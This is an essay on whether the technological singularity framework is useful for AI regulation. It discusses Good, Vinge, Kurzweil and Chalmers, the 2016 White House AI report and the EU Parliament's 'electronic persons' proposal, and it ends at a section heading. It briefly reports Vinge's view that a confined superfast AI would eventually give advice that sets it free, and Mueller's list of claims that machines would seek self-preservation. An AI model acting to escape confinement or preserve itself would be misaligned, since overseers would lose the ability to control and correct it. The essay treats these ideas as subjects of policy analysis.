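# Is the singularity framework useful for thinking about AI regulation?

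## What the singularity framework says and what a rule needs

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people make technological change too fast or too strange to predict or control. Those who expect it usually claim that progress is accelerating and that machines far more capable than humans will cause a sharp break. Together these claims form the singularity framework, which the statistician I. J. Good, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil developed between the 1960s and the 2000s. The framework had little bearing on law for most of that time. Since 2016, officials, legislators and AI companies have had to decide whether to write rules with it in mind.

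The framework divides people who agree that AI needs rules. Some think it does harm because a legislator who expects a superhuman machine may neglect the software that already screens job applicants, or may overestimate what machines can do and support drastic bans. Others think that systems able to improve their own successors could advance faster than any legislature can act, so rules written after the fact would come too late. People who share a forecast for the next few years can still disagree about the framework, partly because they disagree about what a lawmaker can do with a forecast.

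Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system about as capable as a person across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI differ, which matters when a statute uses the term. Superintelligence is a system far more capable than the best humans in nearly all cognitive fields. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system improves AI systems, and the improved systems then do the same.

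### The original claims

Good, a wartime codebreaker alongside Alan Turing, treated machine intelligence as an engineering problem. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) supposed that the hard part was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with that of a human baby could then be built at many times the expense, and a baby Newton for a little more. People would educate the machine, show it how its own hardware works, and have it design a bigger and cheaper successor. Good expected science to then advance far faster than it ever had. He also considered who should own such a machine, and thought there should eventually be only one, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

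The passage people usually quote came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Chalmers (2010) quotes the passage in *The Singularity*, a philosopher's analysis of the argument, but stops just before that condition.

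Good described a step-by-step process in which machines design other machines. At each step, somebody could in principle check which system did the design work and whether the new system outperforms its designer. He did not claim to see far ahead, and asked of the machines that would design later machines, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Vinge (1993) made that ignorance the centre of the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He compared the coming change with the gap between humans and other animals. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, while people can run "what if" experiments in their heads, thousands of times faster. If other minds could run such experiments faster still, human experience would no longer be a guide to what happens. Vinge called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He said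 science-fiction writers had already found that they couldn't see past a certain point in the future when they extrapolated diligently.

Vinge expected to see signs before the singularity. Automation would take over higher and higher levels of work, and radical ideas would become commonplace sooner. He also named evidence that would count against his prediction. If designing new hardware became too complex to automate, hardware performance would level off in the early 2000s and the runaway would never come. He expected the singularity itself to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers, who would think they were only adjusting some parameters.

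Vinge had little hope for law. He argued that advances in automation give their owners an economic or military advantage, so banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Confining a machine would fail too, because a mind running a million times faster than its keepers would eventually think of advice that would set it free as a side effect. Rules built into the machine, if strict enough to be safe, would make it less capable than rivals without them. People could still choose the initial conditions, but Vinge doubted that they would know which ones to choose.

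In the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, published online by the Kurzweil Library as *The Six Epochs* (2005), Kurzweil defines the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He illustrates this with a lake owner who goes on holiday, thinking it safe because lily pads cover less than one percent of the water. The pads double every few days, and after seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead. Kurzweil thinks the rate of technological progress doubles every decade, so he expects the twenty-first century to bring about 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, he attributes the acceleration to positive feedback, in which each stage of evolution produces better methods that are used to build the next.

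The lake owner could have worked out when the lily pads would cover his lake by counting them twice, a few days apart. Kurzweil's acceleration, if it is real, is predictable in the same way, and he says that the growth rates will stay finite and only appear to rupture history. His claim that the trend is reaching the "knee of the curve" is less useful, because an exponential curve has the same shape everywhere and its apparent bend depends on how the axes are scaled. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his date for the singularity, 2045, as largely an extrapolation of hardware trends, combined with a guess at how much computation it would take to disrupt society.

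### Claims that come apart

The claims in the singularity framework can be accepted or rejected separately, though people tend to treat them as a package. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report for policy makers by the London think tank Sapience Project, reduces careful accounts of the singularity to three elements. Acceleration is a rising rate of growth in some quantity, such as computation per dollar or economic output. Discontinuity is a turning point past which people cannot foresee events, much as an observer cannot see past the event horizon of a black hole. Superintelligence is intelligence so far above the human range that measures such as IQ stop meaning anything.

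Eden's best example of someone who accepts only some of the singularity framework's claims is the physicist Eric Chaisson. Chaisson tracks the energy that flows through a given mass of a system in a given time, and finds that it rises from galaxies through living things to machines. He accepts acceleration on that basis, and also accepts that something beyond human intelligence may come next. But he rejects the discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank this step above the earlier ones that produced more complex systems.

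Other writers combine these ideas differently. The mathematician John von Neumann spoke in the 1950s of an approaching "essential singularity" in history, and Vinge reads him as thinking of ordinary progress, with acceleration and a break but no superhuman minds. Kurzweil extrapolates smooth curves through the period that Vinge thinks nobody can foresee. Good's explosion starts with one machine, so it doesn't require a general law of acceleration. Chalmers distinguishes a rise in intelligence from a rise in speed within the explosion itself. If machines design processors, and each doubling of speed halves the time to the next, then intervals of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. Either rise could happen without the other.

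Eden also points out an ambiguity in the term "singularity" that has caused trouble in public debate. Some writers mean that artificial minds will surpass people, often harming them. Others, including Kurzweil, mean that people will merge with their technology and become superintelligent themselves. A law about training large AI models would address the first prospect but might not cover brain implants.

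A regulator who accepts only acceleration has reason to review rules often and to set thresholds that change over time. One who accepts superintelligence but not discontinuity can expect warning and a chance to learn from weaker systems. The case for acting in advance on a danger that nobody has yet observed rests mostly on discontinuity, which Chaisson drops.

### Chalmers's argument and its sceptics

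Chalmers wrote the argument out in premises so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say where it fails. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to what people now call AGI. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

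1. Equivalence: before long AI will exist, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a much slower timetable than Vinge's or Kurzweil's. In 2010 he said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he put its chance of arriving before 2100 at somewhat over half.

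Chalmers's main support for equivalence is that the brain is a machine, that people will in time be able to simulate it closely, and that a simulation which reproduces its behaviour would count as AI. This conflicts with familiar philosophical criticisms of AI. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought. John Searle and Ned Block allow that a machine could emulate human thought but deny that it would therefore have a mind. Chalmers replies to Dreyfus and Penrose that an artificial system could use whatever physical processes the brain uses. He answers Searle and Block by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. This second reply also applies to law, because a system with superintelligent output will change the world whether or not it understands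 anything. A regulator therefore need not wait for philosophers to settle whether machines can have minds.

Extension, the step from AI to AI+, depends on how engineers build AI. If they reach AI by programming or machine learning, they can probably get AI+ by improving the program or lengthening the learning. To reject this step, a sceptic has to claim that humans are at or near a peak of possible intelligence, or that the human ability to build minds stops at exactly the human level. Chalmers finds neither claim very plausible, and few of his critics rely on them.

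Amplification is the weakest step in the argument, as Chalmers acknowledges. It depends on a "proportionality thesis" that a gain in intelligence brings an equal or greater gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine designs a successor that is better by a fixed factor δ, the level after n generations is δⁿ times the starting level. With gains of 10 percent, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the level never rises more than about 21 percent above where it began, so an initial gain of 10 percent doesn't show that an explosion will follow. The computer scientist Drew McDermott raised this objection about shrinking gains, and Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, calls the growth assumptions scientifically implausible.

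Chalmers's defence is that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in the designs. Turing helped to produce the computer, while an average person would have produced nothing of importance. One comparison is weak support for a thesis about many generations of machines. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, which answers 26 commentaries, Chalmers thinks the success of his case may depend largely on this thesis, and regrets that none of the commentators concentrated on it. He also repeats a parody from a teacher in one of his audiences, in which a superteacher is better than any existing teacher at all teaching, including the teaching of teachers, so a "teaching explosion" must follow. Nobody expects such an explosion, so a defender of Good's argument has to explain why designing machines differs from training teachers. The obvious answer is that pupils' brains have fixed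 limits and machines do not, but that claim about machines also needs evidence.

Chalmers gives a version of the argument that doesn't require intelligence to be a single, measurable thing, which critics often say it is not. This version assumes that growth in some capacity, such as programming, also increases the ability to build systems with more of it, and that other abilities people care about rise along with it. An explosion in programming ability would then raise the others too. Sceptics reply that the link may fail, because excellent programming need not bring skill at science or war. This version is more useful to a regulator, because an official can test programming ability far more easily than superintelligence.

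Chalmers uses "defeaters" to mean anything that prevents intelligent systems from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a world war or an energy shortage. Others are motivational, such as people not wanting to build AI+ or stopping others from building it. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard the argument as a talk, complained on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) that Chalmers left AI, AI+ and AI++ undefined and that the exception for defeaters covered anything that might get in the way. The published paper defines these terms and limits defeaters to what blocks the use of an existing capacity. If the capacity does not exist, a premise is false. The exception is still large, and as Prinz (2013) puts it, the likelihood of AI++ depends on the likelihood of defeaters.

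Law is one of these defeaters, since Chalmers lists legal, financial and military means of prevention. He thinks motivational defeaters are the likeliest kind, though he doubts that prevention could succeed indefinitely. Cadets and staff at West Point agreed, when he asked them, that the United States government would not try to stop AI+ because of its risks, since a foreign power might then get there first. Vinge objects to bans for the same reason. But Vinge concluded that the singularity will come if it can, whereas Chalmers's argument leaves open whether people will prevent it, so someone can accept all three of its premises and still think regulation worth attempting.

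Two commentators, McDermott and Daniel Dennett, thought the singularity a poor use of attention. McDermott ranked environmental catastrophe and nuclear war above it, and Dennett ranked dependence on the Internet above it. Chalmers answers that even a one percent chance of a singularity within a century justifies having a hundred people or so think hard about it, which leaves millions free to work on the environment. This defence of research seems right to methodical planners and sceptics alike, but it does not carry over directly to legislation, because a parliament has few days for AI bills and a statute binds people who never accepted the one percent estimate.

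### Four requirements

A workable rule about any hazard needs a definition of what it covers, an observable trigger for each duty, a response that is available in time, and an authority that can check compliance and enforce the rule. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and reactors routinely deal with all four.

American law defines a drug partly by whether the company selling it intends it to treat or prevent disease. Peppermint oil is a food when sold as a flavouring and a drug when sold as a remedy for a bowel complaint, and an official can usually tell which by reading the label. There is no similarly easy test for superintelligence, which on Eden's account is the level at which the usual measures lose their meaning. A legislator who wants a definition will do better to name particular capacities, as Chalmers's restatement does, or to describe the activity to be regulated.

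A trigger is the observable fact that brings a legal duty or restriction into force. In the United States, a hobbyist must register a drone that weighs more than 250 grams. Weight is a crude proxy for danger, but anyone with a kitchen scale can check it. The dates predicted by the framework's proponents make bad triggers. Good guessed 1978 in one essay, and in the next he thought the machine would more likely than not arrive before 2000. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, predicted a singularity by 2021 and later disowned the estimate. Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, so his prediction could still prove right. The missed dates are good evidence that proponents could not predict when the mechanism would play out, though they do not refute the mechanism itself.

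Even a well-chosen trigger is useless if nobody can act between the moment it trips and the harm. American design rules for nuclear power plants require a protection system that starts automatically, because in some accidents the operators would not have time to read the instruments and confer. Estimates of how much time AI regulators would have vary widely. Chalmers's "soon after" allows decades, while Vinge wondered what would happen within a month or two of the event, "or a day or two". A legislature could amend a statute if it had decades, but if it had only days it would need a shutdown power already in place, perhaps one that works without a human decision.

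Nuclear law also separates checking from enforcement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency measure nuclear material, fix seals to containers and install cameras. If a state cheats, the agency's board can report it to the United Nations Security Council, but the agency cannot punish anyone itself. Good's proposal of a single machine under the United Nations would have needed both powers, and he did not say how the organisation would get them. The officers at West Point had seen that a national authority can inspect the laboratories in its own country, but that the developers it worries about most may be abroad.

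### Acting early and acting late

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a timing problem with every new technology, now called the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to steer because few people depend on it and little money has been invested in it, but nobody knows what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, industries and habits have formed around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge's example was the motor car. A British royal commission in the early twentieth century thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. The commissioners could have redirected the technology at little expense, but they didn't know there was a reason to.

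The dilemma supports both sides of the argument over the singularity framework. Defenders can argue that, if Good is right, waiting is more dangerous than Collingridge supposed, because a machine that outthinks its makers may leave them no later stage at which to correct anything. Critics can point to the commissioners and their dust. People who legislate for a technology before they know its effects tend to aim at the wrong thing, and a framework that concentrates on superintelligence may lead them to do the same.

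Collingridge advised accepting ignorance and preferring decisions that people can easily reverse if they prove mistaken. This suits gradual change, but it assumes that errors show up while there is still time to fix them. If change is discontinuous, they might not. How much a regulator can rely on trial and error therefore depends on how sharp the break will be.

Vinge's and Good's accounts leave that regulator in different positions. If human models fail past a certain point, as Vinge argued, nobody can write sensible rules for what lies beyond it, because the drafters could not describe what they were regulating or say which response would work. Regulation needs something foreseeable to act on, and Good's process could provide it, at least in its early steps, which would take place in laboratories with staff, budgets and electricity bills. An inspector could ask how much of the design work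 machines now do, how long each generation takes to produce the next, and whether the latest improvement was larger or smaller than the one before. The answers would bear on the proportionality thesis, and collecting them would not require predicting life after superintelligence. But Vinge also expected the decisive step to surprise the researchers who took it. If he was right, an inspector who reads their records will find out no sooner than they do.

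## Two early official responses, in Washington in 2016 and Brussels in 2017

In October 2016 the Obama administration set out an official view of the singularity in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Ed Felten, a computer scientist who later wrote essays on the singularity, co-chaired the subcommittee that developed the report. The officials considered the singularity and set it aside. Four months later, in a resolution that also mentioned machines surpassing human intellect, the European Parliament asked for a study of whether some robots should become "electronic persons". Critics thought the Parliament had let science fiction into a legal text, although the drafting history points to a more ordinary cause.

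### What the White House concluded

Most of the White House report concerns self-driving cars, drones, research funding and biased software in the courts. It discusses the singularity in about half a page and two footnotes. The Council saw a wide gap between general AI, its name for AGI, and the AI of the day, which played games or labelled images. It agreed with what it called the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. John Holdren, the president's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote in the cover letter that machines were "very unlikely" to match human intelligence broadly in the next 20 years, or by 2036.

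The Council's reasons were mostly historical. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herb Simon predicted that a computer would beat people at chess within a decade, and it took 40 years. Early forecasts about machine translation were just as optimistic. Engineers had needed separate methods for each narrow application, and nobody had extended any of them to general intelligence. The Council warned against assuming that a machine that does one task well could do many others.

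The Council described the intelligence explosion fairly, but in a footnote it called such growth far from certain and perhaps impossible. The footnote also included another plausible future, in which machine intelligence passes the human level and keeps rising gradually. In Eden's terms, the Council allowed for superintelligence without discontinuity.

The report concluded that concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy", because the right policies for the near to medium term were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified. It said the best way to prepare for speculative risks was to deal with existing security, privacy and safety problems, and to invest in research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them. It considered some attention to harmful superintelligence prudent, but said this concern should not be the main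 driver of AI policy.

The Council's argument about policy mattered more than its forecast that general AI was very unlikely by 2036. The forecast matters little if the right policies are the same whether or not it is correct. The Council also gave readers reasons to doubt the forecast. It cited a review that found technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than a coin toss, and a survey in which half the AI researchers who responded gave general AI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040. Even odds by 2040 are hard to reconcile with a very low chance by 2036. The Council fairly said that the survey's predictions were highly uncertain, but so was its own forecast.

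The Council did ask how a government would notice that general AI was approaching. Some researchers at its workshops suggested watching for AI that succeeded at broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all the routine cleaning in a house as well as a person. Others suggested watching for a single method that replaced several separate ones, or for progress on a specific technical problem. They most often named transfer learning, in which a system that has learned to translate English into Spanish can quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write poetry in Russian. The Council recommended that its subcommittee track such milestones and report on them to senior officials, and that companies keep the government informed.

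These milestones are at least roughly observable, but passing one would not have triggered any legal effect. Companies would have reported their progress voluntarily, and the Council did not propose giving anyone the power to check their reports.

### The replies

In *White House submissions and report on AI safety*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California organisation that studies how to make superhuman AI safe, called the result "very promising" and the recommendations on AGI reasonable. Nate Soares of MIRI had already advised the White House against broad regulation, because experts disagreed so much about the future of AI and because AI research could save lives soon. He wanted technical research on safety and control and, in the longer term, incentives for developers to cooperate rather than race each other.

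MIRI took the fears as seriously as anyone, yet it asked for much the same near-term policy as officials who thought them speculative, which is some evidence for the Council's argument. It also reprinted a comment from Stephen Smith of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, who reported that most AI researchers were sceptical of superintelligence. Smith added that machines trading on financial markets already acted faster than people could supervise them. For that reason, Smith still wanted the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings, which would be useful whether or not an intelligence explosion is coming.

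Bill Hibbard, who wrote a 2002 book on superintelligent machines, was much less satisfied with the White House report. The report mentions that many people compare AI's promise with the effect of mobile computing. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, Hibbard (2016) wrote that the right comparison was with the first appearance of life and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public, but gave no evidence.

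Hibbard argued more convincingly that a low estimate of AI's impact had produced weak recommendations. The Council wanted transparency from state and local governments that used federal money to buy software for consequential decisions about individuals. Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He also wanted the government to detect and analyse powerful AI systems around the world, with the kind of effort it devotes to nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. No government would build a detection network on that scale to find biased hiring software, so if Hibbard was right about what was coming, the best policies did depend on how large AI's impact would be.

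### When the probability matters

The Council's argument is valid for any policy that is best whether or not superintelligence is a danger. For example, if security research deserves funding either way, a government can fund it without settling the question. The argument is weaker for policies that help only if the fears are right and that take a long time to put in place.

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose security research brings a net benefit of 2 if the fears are wrong and 5 if they are right. A licensing system for advanced AI takes five years to build and costs 1. It averts a loss of 20 if the fears are right, and nothing if they are wrong. Let p be the probability that the fears are right.

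| Policy | Net result if the fears are wrong | Net result if the fears are right | Worth starting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security research | +2 | +5 | Whatever p is |
| Licensing system | −1 | +19 | If p is above 5 percent |

The expected gain from licensing is 20p − 1, which is positive when p is above 5 percent. An official who puts the probability at 6 percent should start building the licensing system, but one who puts it at 4 percent should not. Both could think the fears are probably wrong, so that belief isn't enough to decide whether to build it.

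The calculation assumes that officials must build the licensing system now or never. If they could set it up overnight, they would do better to wait for proof and spend the money only if they needed to. Waiting fails when the warning is shorter than the five years it takes to build the system. Let w be the chance of getting at least five years' warning if the fears are right. Waiting is then worth 19pw, and building now is better when p is above 1/(20 − 19w). That threshold is 5 percent with no chance of adequate warning, about 9.5 percent with an even chance, and about 34 percent with a nine-in-ten chance. If adequate warning is certain, waiting is always at least as good as building now.

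President Obama seems to have thought adequate warning very likely. In an interview with *Wired* that MIRI quoted, he said it was somewhat prudent to think about benchmarks for general intelligence. If it arrived in three or five decades, he expected that "our kids, or our grandkids" would see it coming and work out what to do. Someone who shares that confidence can reasonably wait even if p is fairly high. Vinge expected the decisive step to come as a surprise, so he would put w close to zero.

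The example can also be abused. The loss of 20 is arbitrary, and if a campaigner replaces it with 20,000, the threshold for the case without warning falls to 0.005 percent. Almost any measure then looks worth building, even one that would not work. It is just as easy to set the cost of 1 too low, since licensing might delay useful medicines or protect large companies from new competitors. A legislator shown such a calculation should first ask how anyone knows the proposed system would prevent the loss.

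Institutions often take this long. The European Commission proposed the EU's general data protection law in January 2012, and it applied from May 2018. President Eisenhower proposed an international atomic agency in December 1953, and its statute came into force in 1957, before the agency had many inspectors. In 2012 Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration to bring civilian drones into American airspace, and the first general rule for small commercial drones took effect in August 2016. Safety research can be slower still. Researchers told the National Science and Technology Council that major advances in computer science had often taken 15 years or more from the laboratory to industrial maturity.

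By writing "almost", the Council allowed for some of this, and its support for long-term research was an early start on slow work. But it recommended no legal preparation specific to general AI, such as a reporting duty or a power of inspection. The claim that policies are the same either way is convincing for testing and research but weak for licensing, inspection and treaties, the policies that people with Hibbard's expectations most want.

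### The forecast at its halfway point

October 2026 is halfway through the 20 years in the cover letter. People already disagree about whether the strongest models count as AGI, and forecasts of when a system clearly will vary widely. In July 2026, the forecasting site Metaculus listed October 2032 as the forecast date for the first general AI system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reported a median forecast of 2050 from its experts, based on a demanding definition of AGI and the assumption that it arrives this century. The White House forecast may still come true under a strict definition, but "very unlikely" now looks too confident.

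The Council's technical premise has held up less well. The Council thought the need for separate methods stood in the way of a general system, yet one language model can now translate, write poems and software, and work on research mathematics. AI has largely passed the milestones for transfer learning and for unifying separate methods, while the housecleaning robot seems further off. The Council also worried that competition would make laboratories secretive and progress harder to monitor. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without publishing its size or training method, and gave competition as one of the reasons.

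A licensing system begun in 2016 on the five-year schedule would have been ready in 2021, a year before ChatGPT, but it might not have worked well. Researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, so the drafters would have been defining advanced AI without knowing what it would look like. They might have written rules for household robots, much as the royal commission in Collingridge's example worried about dust. A trained staff with the power to demand information from developers could have been a lasting benefit of starting early, because its usefulness depends less on guessing the technology correctly.

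### Electronic persons

The European Parliament started from a different problem. Its Legal Affairs Committee set up a working group on robotics in January 2015, primarily to draw up civil law rules, according to the Parliament's *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the committee. Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member responsible for the text. The full Parliament adopted a revised version, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017. The text was a request to the European Commission, which alone can propose EU legislation of this kind.

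The resolution opens with Frankenstein's monster and the Golem of Prague, which hurt its reception among engineers. One of its recitals, the numbered statements that give the reasons for a text, notes a possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity". Another mentions Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, but only to say that they must be directed at designers, producers and operators because they cannot be converted into machine code.

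The liability problem takes up far more of the text. Suppose a care robot learns from experience how to lift patients, and one day injures someone with a movement nobody foresaw. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, the patient had to prove the damage, a defect in the robot and a causal link between the two. If the robot learned the dangerous movement after leaving the factory in good order, the patient might not be able to prove a defect. The care home may have followed the manual and done nothing negligent. Parliament concluded that traditional rules would not identify who should pay when a robot makes autonomous decisions.

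That conclusion is too strong even by the resolution's own account. Parliament acknowledged in another recital that manufacturers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does, meaning they would pay without anyone having to prove fault. A legislature could close much of the gap by making one of them strictly liable.

In paragraph 59, Parliament asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions". The first were compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robot, like car insurance, and a compensation fund for damage that insurance did not cover. People who paid into a fund might have their liability limited. A registration number would link each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could find out who had paid into it. The last was to give at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots a legal status "in the long run" as electronic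 persons responsible for making good any damage they cause.

An electronic person would resemble a company, which an injured customer can sue and which pays from its own assets. But a robot has no assets unless people provide them. In the original draft, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) addressed this by letting the compensation fund also take in investments, donations and payments for the robot's services. The adopted text leaves out the robot's earnings but keeps the electronic person. By then the insurance and the fund could compensate the patient on their own, so it is difficult to see what legal personality added.

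The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction* described the proposal as shifting responsibility from the owner or manufacturer to the robot. That would benefit the manufacturer, and it would leave the patient worse off if the robot's fund were too small. Parliament guarded against part of this risk by insisting that victims of personal injury should not receive less compensation merely because the agent was not human.

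The proposal also lacked a workable test for when electronic personality would apply. Parliament suggested applying it where robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently. It defined autonomy as the ability to make decisions and carry them out without external control, and noted that autonomy comes in degrees. A court would have had to decide how much was enough, probably after an accident. A public register of robots by category would have been easier to apply, because an official can look up a registration number.

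### The open letter and what followed

In 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, wrote an open letter asking the Commission not to create electronic persons. Euronews (2018) reported more than 150 signatories from robotics, AI, law, medicine and ethics, who called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The number later reached about 220. The signatories still wanted European rules to protect robot users and third parties.

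UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the argument in full. The signatories denied that liability for damage by self-learning robots was impossible to prove. They thought the claim rested on an inflated view of what the best robots could do and a superficial understanding of machine learning, probably coloured by science fiction and sensational press releases. They then considered three legal models for an electronic person. If robots had the status of natural persons, they would acquire rights to dignity and pay, which would conflict with human rights law. A legal person such as a company has humans who represent and direct it, and the signatories said a robot does not. A trust also needs a human trustee, and would leave the question of liability unresolved.

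The objection about human rights is the weakest of these, because the resolution did not ask for human rights for robots, and companies have legal personality without a right to dignity. The need for human representatives does not rule out legal personality either. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 and provided for two people to act on its behalf. But the signatories were right on the practical point, because an electronic person with human guardians and human contributors would lead the law back to the people it could have held liable in the first place.

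Delvaux answered that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status. Paragraph 59 supports her. According to Hansens, in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she added that she personally preferred to hold liable whoever was best placed to prevent the risk. Her draft, however, had called for new rules on how a machine could be held partly or entirely responsible, and had treated the question of legal status as increasingly urgent. The adopted resolution instead states that, at least for the present, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot.

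In the revision, Parliament also reversed Delvaux's proposal that the more autonomous a robot was, the less responsibility other parties should bear. It decided that greater autonomy should bring greater responsibility for whoever trained the robot. This gives trainers a reason to be careful with the machines whose behaviour is hardest to predict.

The Commission did not take up electronic personality in its AI strategy of April 2018, and a group of liability experts it appointed that year rejected the idea in 2019. The group found personality unnecessary because the harm autonomous systems cause "can and should be attributable to existing persons or bodies" (CR-online, *Expert Group on Liability + New Techn*, 2019). It added that an autonomous system would need funds of its own before personality could help with liability (Inside Privacy, *Commission Expert Group Report on Liability for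 Emerging Digital Technologies*).

Their alternative dealt with the injured patient's problem more directly. They wanted autonomous systems to keep logs where appropriate, and the burden of proof to shift if somebody failed to keep a log or give reasonable access to it. The patient would then not have to work out what the robot had learned when the records were missing. Some academic lawyers thought the experts had dismissed legal personality too quickly. *The Expert Group's Report on Liability for Artificial Intelligence* criticises its "radical exclusion" and the limited attention given to compulsory insurance and compensation funds.

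Parliament itself changed course in 2020, when its resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*, passed by 626 votes to 25, asked for rules under which victims could claim against the operators of AI systems. A companion resolution on intellectual property specified that AI should not have legal personality (Lexgo, *European Parliament proposal for a future-oriented civil liability framework*). In *Refusing to award legal personality to AI* (2020), Papakonstantinou and de Hert thought Parliament was wrong to refuse it, and saw the issue as a choice between writing new law and patching existing tools.

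The EU has mostly adapted existing law. In 2024 it replaced the 1985 product liability directive with one that covers software and takes into account a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold. The new directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and later withdrew it. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its duties on companies and others that the law already treats as persons.

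### Singularity or liability?

The case for blaming singularity thinking rests mainly on the 2016 draft. In it, Delvaux warned that AI could surpass human intellect within a few decades. She added that if humanity were unprepared, this might threaten its ability to control its own creation and even to ensure "the survival of the species". Her passage on Asimov's laws also allowed that robots might one day become self-aware. Someone who read these passages and then reached the idea of electronic persons could easily suppose that singularity thinking had led to it.

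The reasoning in the text's recitals on liability, however, goes from robots that learn and act unpredictably, to the difficulty of finding a responsible party, to the question of a new legal category. The recitals do not mention superintelligence or accelerating progress. The text then lists electronic personality, after insurance and compensation funds, as one way to pay for damage. According to the committee's press text, reproduced as FIAMC's *Robots*, the purpose of electronic personality is to clarify responsibility in cases of damage. Nevejans herself described it as a possible remedy for civil liability in an appeal for signatures on the website of SIDO (2018), a French technology event.

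Parliament's definition of a smart robot also fits this account. It asked for at least a minor physical support and made the ability to learn optional, so a good robotic vacuum cleaner might qualify, but a self-improving program in a data centre would fit awkwardly. Parliament also recommended a gradual and cautious approach in the tradition of Jean Monnet, one of the founders of European integration. That would be an odd choice for anyone expecting a sudden break in history.

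The liability gap is therefore the better explanation. The signatories were still right that the drafters overestimated robots, but the drafters' mistake was about how independent the robots of 2017 were. Believing that future robots will design their own successors is a different mistake, and a person can make either without the other. Delvaux's draft contains both, so singularity thinking may have made electronic persons seem less strange to the committee, and the surviving texts cannot rule that out.

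In her draft, Delvaux asked for legislation covering developments over the next 10 to 15 years, and for an update once it became possible to build robots more autonomous than anyone could reasonably predict. She did not say how the Commission would recognise that moment. The corresponding paragraph of the adopted resolution keeps the 10 to 15 years but omits the request for an update.

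## The argument that the framework misleads regulators

The officials in Washington thought the singularity had little bearing on policy. Other critics think the idea does harm, because lawmakers who believe in it will focus on the wrong things and seek powers they don't need. Milton Mueller, a Georgia Tech professor who has studied information technology policy for four decades, makes this argument most fully in *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Cyber Policy*. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) introduced an earlier version.

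Mueller calls AGI an unscientific myth and holds it largely responsible for the urgency around AI regulation. By AGI he means an all-powerful and fully autonomous machine, which is closer to superintelligence than to AGI in the usual sense. He says the myth rests on three fallacies: that machine intelligence can be general without limit, that machines will have goals and an urge to preserve themselves, and that superior calculation brings unlimited physical power. He argues that the myth diverts policy attention from real problems and encourages sweeping, potentially authoritarian control.

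The singularity framework's claims about machines and the charge that it misleads regulators need separate evidence, because a false belief can lead to useful policy. People once drained marshes because they blamed malaria on bad air, and draining marshes did reduce malaria. Legislators can also waste time acting on a true belief.

### General and unlimited intelligence

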